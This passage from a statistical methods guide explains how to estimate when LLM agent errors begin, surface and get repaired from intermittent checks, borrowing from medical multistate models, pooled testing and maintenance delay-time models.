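The likelihood so far assumes a constant recovery rate after surfacing. But a recent mistake may be easier to fix than one the agent has built on for thirty steps. If recovery slows with the time since *surfacing*, the likelihood needs little change, because the log records that time. We can estimate a separate rate for the first five steps after surfacing, the next five, and so on.

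If recovery slows with the time since *onset*, the repair factor has to go inside the sum. Writing $\rho(w)$ for the recovery rate of a surfaced error $w$ steps after its onset, the likelihood becomes

$$\sum_{t=L+1}^{R} (1-\varepsilon)^{t-L-1}\varepsilon\,(1-\sigma)^{R-t}\sigma \left[\prod_{u=R+1}^{C-1}\bigl(1-\rho(u-t)\bigr)\right]\rho(C-t) .$$

When the recovery rate depends on an error's age, the repair time contains information about the onset. Suppose the rate is $\rho(w) = 0.3 \times 0.9^w$, which falls by a tenth with each step since onset. For the run with $L = 10$ and $R = 20$, at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\sigma = 0.20$, the expected onset is 17.7 if the repair comes at step 21. If the repair comes at step 40, the expected onset is 16.5, because slow repairs are more likely for older errors. With a constant recovery rate, the expected onset is 17.1 in both cases.

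Kapetanakis, Matthews and Hout (2012), in *A semi-Markov model for stroke with piecewise-constant hazards*, used this approach to study how the risk of death changes with time since a stroke. Interviewers saw the 2,316 participants about every two years, so the exact date of a stroke was unknown. The model allows for every possible stroke date between two interviews and divides the time after the stroke into short intervals, each with a constant risk. For 165 participants who had already had a stroke when the study began, the researchers had no earlier healthy interview to use, so they assumed that these people had been healthy at age 40. An agent run that resumes from an unverified saved state would need a similar assumption.

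Kapetanakis and colleagues also point out that if a rate falls fast enough, some people will never make the transition. In the agent example, 5% of errors that surface immediately would never be repaired, compared with 38% of those that surface after ten hidden steps. This makes the mean time from onset to repair infinite, so an analyst could instead report the share of errors repaired within, say, 20 steps of onset.

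## Choosing check spacing and testing the estimates

An analyst who can test saved states has to decide how many steps to leave between checks. Wider gaps save money but lose information, and how much they lose depends on how quickly the state changes.

### What wider gaps cost

Suppose the analyst has $N$ steps of log, divided into gaps of $w$ steps that each begin with a correct state. If an error always lasts until the next check, a gap ends with a failed check with probability $p = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^w$. The observed share of failed checks, $\hat p$, has the binomial variance $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of gaps, $N/w$. The estimated error rate is $\hat\varepsilon = 1-(1-\hat p)^{1/w}$, and a small change in $\hat p$ changes it by $1/[w(1-\varepsilon)^{w-1}]$ times as much. Squaring that factor and multiplying gives

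$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\varepsilon) \approx \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^w}{wN\,(1-\varepsilon)^{w-2}} .$$

Disease surveys that pool samples use the same estimator, where $w$ is the number of people per test. *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance* gives the estimator's confidence interval.

With a check after every step, the variance is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/N$. Wider gaps therefore multiply it by

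$$\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^w}{w\,\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^{w-1}} .$$

For an error rate of 0.02 and a check every 10 steps, this is $0.183/(0.2 \times 0.834) \approx 1.10$. The same formula works for recovery if the gaps begin in error and the repair lasts until the next check. For a recovery rate of 0.20, it gives $0.893/(2 \times 0.134) \approx 3.3$, so the analyst would need 3.3 times as much log for the same precision. One reason is that the agent spends an average of only 4.5 of the 10 steps in error, and the steps after the repair contain no information about the recovery rate.

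Agents can also repair an error, or make a new one, before the next check. The last two columns below allow for this, using the two-state model and long runs with the same rates:

| Steps between checks | Error rate, no returns | Recovery rate, no returns | Error rate, with returns | Recovery rate, with returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
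| 5 | 1.04 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 17 | over 250 | over 300 |

When runs can recover from errors, estimates of the error rate lose almost as much precision as estimates of the recovery rate, because many errors begin and end between checks and the analyst has to infer their number from the recovery rate. The spacing of checks should therefore be based on the shortest waiting time to be measured. Here that is the average repair time of five steps, even though errors are 50 steps apart.

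Checks also cost money. *A methodology for deriving the sensitivity of pooled testing* describes a design problem with a fixed cost per pool and a further cost for each sample in it. Here, a check corresponds to a pool and a step to a sample. If a check costs as much as ten steps and we ignore returns, the most precise estimates for a given budget come from checking every 26 steps for the error rate and every 5 steps for the recovery rate. Checking every 5 steps for both raises the variance of the error rate estimate by 73%, but checking every 26 steps for both makes the variance of the recovery rate estimate 14 times as large.

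The best split between more subjects and more checks per subject can also depend on the state in which subjects begin, according to work on two-state processes cited in *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016). Agent runs normally begin correct, and at an error rate of 0.02 only a third of them go wrong within 20 steps. A large batch of short runs could therefore give a good estimate of the error rate but a poor one of the recovery rate.

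Michel (2020), in *Optimal adaptive sampling for a symmetric two-state continuous time Markov chain*, points out that the best spacing depends on the rates the analyst is trying to estimate. The analyst can test every step in a few pilot runs and use the results to choose the spacing for the rest, or choose each check using the results so far. Barendregt, Webb and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Adaptive Bayesian inference of Markov transition rates*, take the second approach and pick the next observation time that should most reduce the joint uncertainty about the rates. With saved states, this is still non-informative checking, as bisection is.

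### Inspections that prevent failures

A check during a live run can also stop an error before it does more damage. Christer and Waller (1984) applied a maintenance engineering model of this trade-off to industrial plant in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*. In the model, a machine develops a hidden defect, which becomes a failure after a random *delay time* unless an inspection finds it first. For an agent, the defect's appearance corresponds to the error's onset, and the delay time corresponds to the hidden phase.

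Wenbin Wang, in *Delay Time Modelling*, explains the calculation. Defects arise at a rate $\lambda$, and inspections take place every $T$ units of time. A defect that arises at time $u$ has $T-u$ left in which to become a failure. If $F$ is the distribution of the delay time, an inspection costs $c_s$ and a failure costs $c_f$, the cost per unit of time is

$$C(T) = \frac{c_s + c_f\,\lambda\int_0^T F(T-u)\,du}{T},$$

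leaving out the time taken by the inspection itself.

Suppose an agent makes an error every 50 steps, and its hidden phases are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 steps. A check takes as much work as one step, and an error that surfaces by itself adds 20 steps of extra rework. Checking about every 10 steps then minimizes the overhead from checks and extra rework, at 0.25 steps per step of work. The overhead is 0.40 with no checks and 1.02 with a check after every step. If late discovery adds 100 steps instead of 20, the best interval is about 4 steps.

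The schedule that minimizes these costs may be poor for estimation. If this agent repairs errors at a rate of 0.20 per step, checking every ten steps would give an imprecise estimate of the recovery rate. The team could keep that schedule for live runs and test extra saved states afterwards.

Wang describes a hospital that inspected its infusion pumps every six months. Fitting the model to the repair records of two pump types gave mean delay times of about 57 and 108 days, so many defects would have become failures before the next inspection. The best inspection intervals were about 30 and 70 days. Wang cautions that these intervals depended heavily on the estimated cost of a failure, which hospital staff found very hard to assess.

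Records from a machine inspected on a poor schedule can be suitable. *A delay-time model for repairable machinery* derives the likelihood from failure times and the number of defects found at each inspection, then uses it to estimate the best inspection interval. Without such records, Christer and Waller asked technicians at each repair how long ago an inspection could first have revealed the defect. Wang reports that experts found such questions hard to answer, and reviewers of agent runs might too.

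Records may also leave part of the model undetermined. At a copper works with weekly inspections, the fitted probability that an inspection would find a defect was 0.90, with a standard error of about 3.2, even though a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The records determined the rate of defects well but contained almost no information about how many the inspections missed. An analyst of agent logs can plant errors to measure directly how many the checks miss. This is one of five useful tests of a fitted model.

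### Simulating logs with known onsets

The analyst simulates several hundred batches of runs from the fitted rates and records the true state at every step. The analyst then applies the real check schedule, step limits and rules for saving logs to the simulated runs, deletes everything the real log would not show, and refits the model to each batch.

The average estimate should be close to the rate that generated the data, and about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals should contain that rate. With 500 batches, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about one percentage point, so 90% coverage would be a clear failure.

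A consistent bias points to a programming mistake, an estimator that ignores part of the checking process, or too few runs. If the estimates form two clusters, with the error rate and surfacing rate swapped between them, the schedule needs more checks on runs that still look normal. A method's reported uncertainty can shrink while its estimates move away from the true rates, so a small uncertainty doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Barendregt and colleagues therefore measured performance by the squared distance from the known rates.

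Charniga and colleagues similarly recommend applying the censoring and truncation to a fitted delay distribution before comparing it with real data, because the unadjusted distribution may not look like the recorded delays even if the model is right. For agents, useful comparisons include the share of errors that have surfaced by each step and the share of quiet runs that fail a final test. If the simulated and real shares disagree, the assumed rates probably have the wrong shape.

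Simulating from the fitted model can't show that the model describes real agents. The analyst should also simulate runs that violate its assumptions, such as runs with silent repairs or a mix of easy and hard tasks, and fit the original model to them to see how much the estimates change. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports tests on synthetic runs and lists validation on raw runs from two public agent benchmarks, SWE-bench and τ-bench, as future work.

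### Planting errors in real runs

To plant an error, the analyst restores a saved correct state, introduces a mistake at a randomly chosen step, and lets the agent continue under the usual checks. An unchanged rerun from the same state serves as a control, since the agent may make mistakes on its own. The analyst can use planted errors to test the onset intervals, the surfacing rate and the recovery rate, but not to estimate the error rate, because the analyst decides how many errors to plant.

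Every interval should contain the planted step. If the error was already present at $L$, the check that set $L$ missed it. If the log shows a sign of trouble before the planted step, either the sign is a false alarm or the agent had already made a mistake of its own. If planted errors take much longer to surface than the model predicts, the fitted surfacing rate is probably too high. If the later states are correct but the log shows no sign of a repair, the model needs to allow for silent repair.

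*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) shows why to measure missed errors and false alarms separately. One of its checks recalculates a run's stated total from the tool results the agent received. In a direct comparison with a monitor, this check caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 cases. Failing such a check is good evidence for $R$, but passing it can't set $L$ for errors in general, because the check misses 40% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the share caught to 96%.

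The age of an error can also affect detection. In the same work, a monitor that used the history of a run outperformed one without memory by 0.09 within three steps of onset and by 0.40 after nine or more. Testing planted errors at several ages would show whether it is reasonable to assume a constant surfacing rate. Controls also matter for recovery, since simple resampling recovered 16% of failures, compared with 45% for rolling back and rerunning flagged runs.

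Planted errors can differ from natural ones in ways that change both rates. When an agent misunderstands a task, the same misunderstanding may stop it from recognizing evidence of its mistake. If the analyst secretly changes a number in a file, the agent's history still contains the correct number, so the agent may notice the conflict quickly. But it may also trust its history, leave the file closed, and take longer to find the planted error than it would take to find one of its own.

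A planted error is more realistic if it leads the agent to form a false belief itself. To imitate the directory run, the analyst could make a command to change directory fail silently at a random step, so that the agent continues in the wrong directory with a history that looks normal. Natural mistakes also concentrate in difficult tasks and decisions, so planting errors uniformly would put too many in easy places. The analyst should match the kinds of error and task found in real logs, and keep the runs that recover as well as those that fail.

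### Locating some onsets exactly

The analyst can test every saved state in a random subsample of runs or have people read those runs in full. Bisection takes fewer tests, but it can miss an error that the agent repaired. The subsample should come from all runs, including those in which no error surfaced, because checking those runs shows how many errors were silently repaired or still hidden at the end.

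In some designs, the analyst oversamples runs with wide intervals. The likelihood can account for this if the selection depends only on recorded data, but *Optimal design of observational studies* warns against calculating plain averages from such a sample.

The comparison should use the model's onset probabilities from before anyone located the onset. In the earlier example, $L = 10$, $R = 20$ and the expected onset is 17.1. If the onsets in 50 such runs average 15.5, the difference is more than four standard errors. Errors are then probably staying hidden longer than the model predicts, or the error rate is highest soon after the last check.

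To compare onsets across intervals of different lengths, the analyst calculates for each run the model's probability that the onset came before the step where reviewers located it, plus half the probability of that step. Across many runs, these values should average about one half. A lower average means the real onsets come earlier than predicted, and a higher one means they come later. Onsets outside their intervals point to a different problem, such as a check that doesn't cover the error or reviewers who define the error differently.

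### Removing some of the checks

The analyst can also refit the model using only every second or fifth check. The standard errors will grow, but the estimated rates should stay about the same. Since both fits use the same runs, the best way to judge the difference between their estimates is to resample whole runs many times and repeat both fits on each resample.

Suppose the true error rate is 0.02 and the recovery rate is 0.20, but the test randomly fails 2% of correct states. A model that assumes perfect checks gives these estimates:

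| Checks kept | Steps between checks | $\hat\varepsilon$ | $\hat\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0.032 | 0.26 |
| Every second | 4 | 0.028 | 0.23 |
| Every fifth | 10 | 0.026 | 0.21 |

False test failures look like very short errors, and they add less to the rate per step when the gaps between checks are longer. A real mixture of short and long errors also makes the estimated error and recovery rates fall as the gaps grow. The analyst can tell the two apart by repeating the test on the same saved state. If the failure was random, the test will sometimes pass, whereas a real error will still be there.

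The naive rates, which ignore unseen changes, would fail this test. In one malaria comparison with 49 weeks between surveys, Castro and colleagues estimated an infection rate 5.6 times as high with their model as with the naive method. They expected very little difference between the two methods with surveys about ten weeks apart.

Estimates can also shift because the rates change during a run, in which case the analyst could fit separate rates for each stage. *Estimating Transition Rates in Two-State Non-Homogeneous Markov Jump Processes with Intermittent Observations* (2025) offers another method for changing rates, but recommends *msm* when rates are constant. Stable estimates after thinning are encouraging, but they can't rule out a flaw that affects every check equally, such as a test that never covers part of the task.

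### Allowing for checks prompted by suspicion

If the log contains only the agent's own checks, their timing may depend on whether something is wrong. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (2025) says an analyst can ignore the timing of visits if the models for visits and for changes of state share no parameters. Otherwise, the analyst needs to model both jointly. Spreafico and colleagues assumed that visits didn't depend on disease, but noted that patients with complaints may come earlier.

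We can test how much this matters by assuming that the agent is $k$ times as likely to check a wrong state as a correct one. If a share $q$ of checks fail, the share of all states that are wrong is

$$\frac{q}{q + k(1-q)} .$$

In the earlier example, a quarter of the checks failed and $k$ was 3, which gives the true share of 10%. Assuming $k = 2$ would give 14%, and assuming $k = 0.5$, as for an overconfident agent, would give 40%. To estimate the error and recovery rates, the analyst includes in the likelihood the probability of checking or not checking at each step, then refits the model for each $k$.

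If the main conclusion changes within a plausible range of $k$, the agent's own checks aren't enough to support it. A few randomly scheduled checks can narrow the range. If 10% of the random checks fail and 25% of the agent's own do, $k$ is about 3.

### What to report

Readers need enough information to judge how much of an estimate comes from the log and how much from the model. A report should therefore state:

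- the definition of onset, including whether a false belief counts as an error, and the definition of recovery, including whether its rate counts from onset or from surfacing;
- how the analyst chose $L$ and $R$, the spacing of the checks, and the median and range of the interval widths;
- how many runs ended without an error surfacing, how many of those had a final test, and how the likelihood treated the rest;
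- whether the model allows silent repair, and what evidence determines its rate or supports leaving it out;
- each estimated rate with its confidence interval, beside the rates obtained by placing every onset at the earliest and latest possible step.

For the earlier example of 100 runs checked once, the last item would be an error rate of 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.067), alongside the estimates of 0.0625 and 0.040 from the two extreme placements.

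If the data exclude errors that surfaced or ended too late, Charniga and colleagues also recommend reporting estimates with and without the correction for truncation. They ask for the sample size, the spread and main quantiles of each delay, and the data and code. A team that can't share its logs can publish draws from the joint distribution of the fitted parameters. For agents, each draw should pair every error rate with its surfacing rate, because the two can trade off against each other and separate ranges would hide this.
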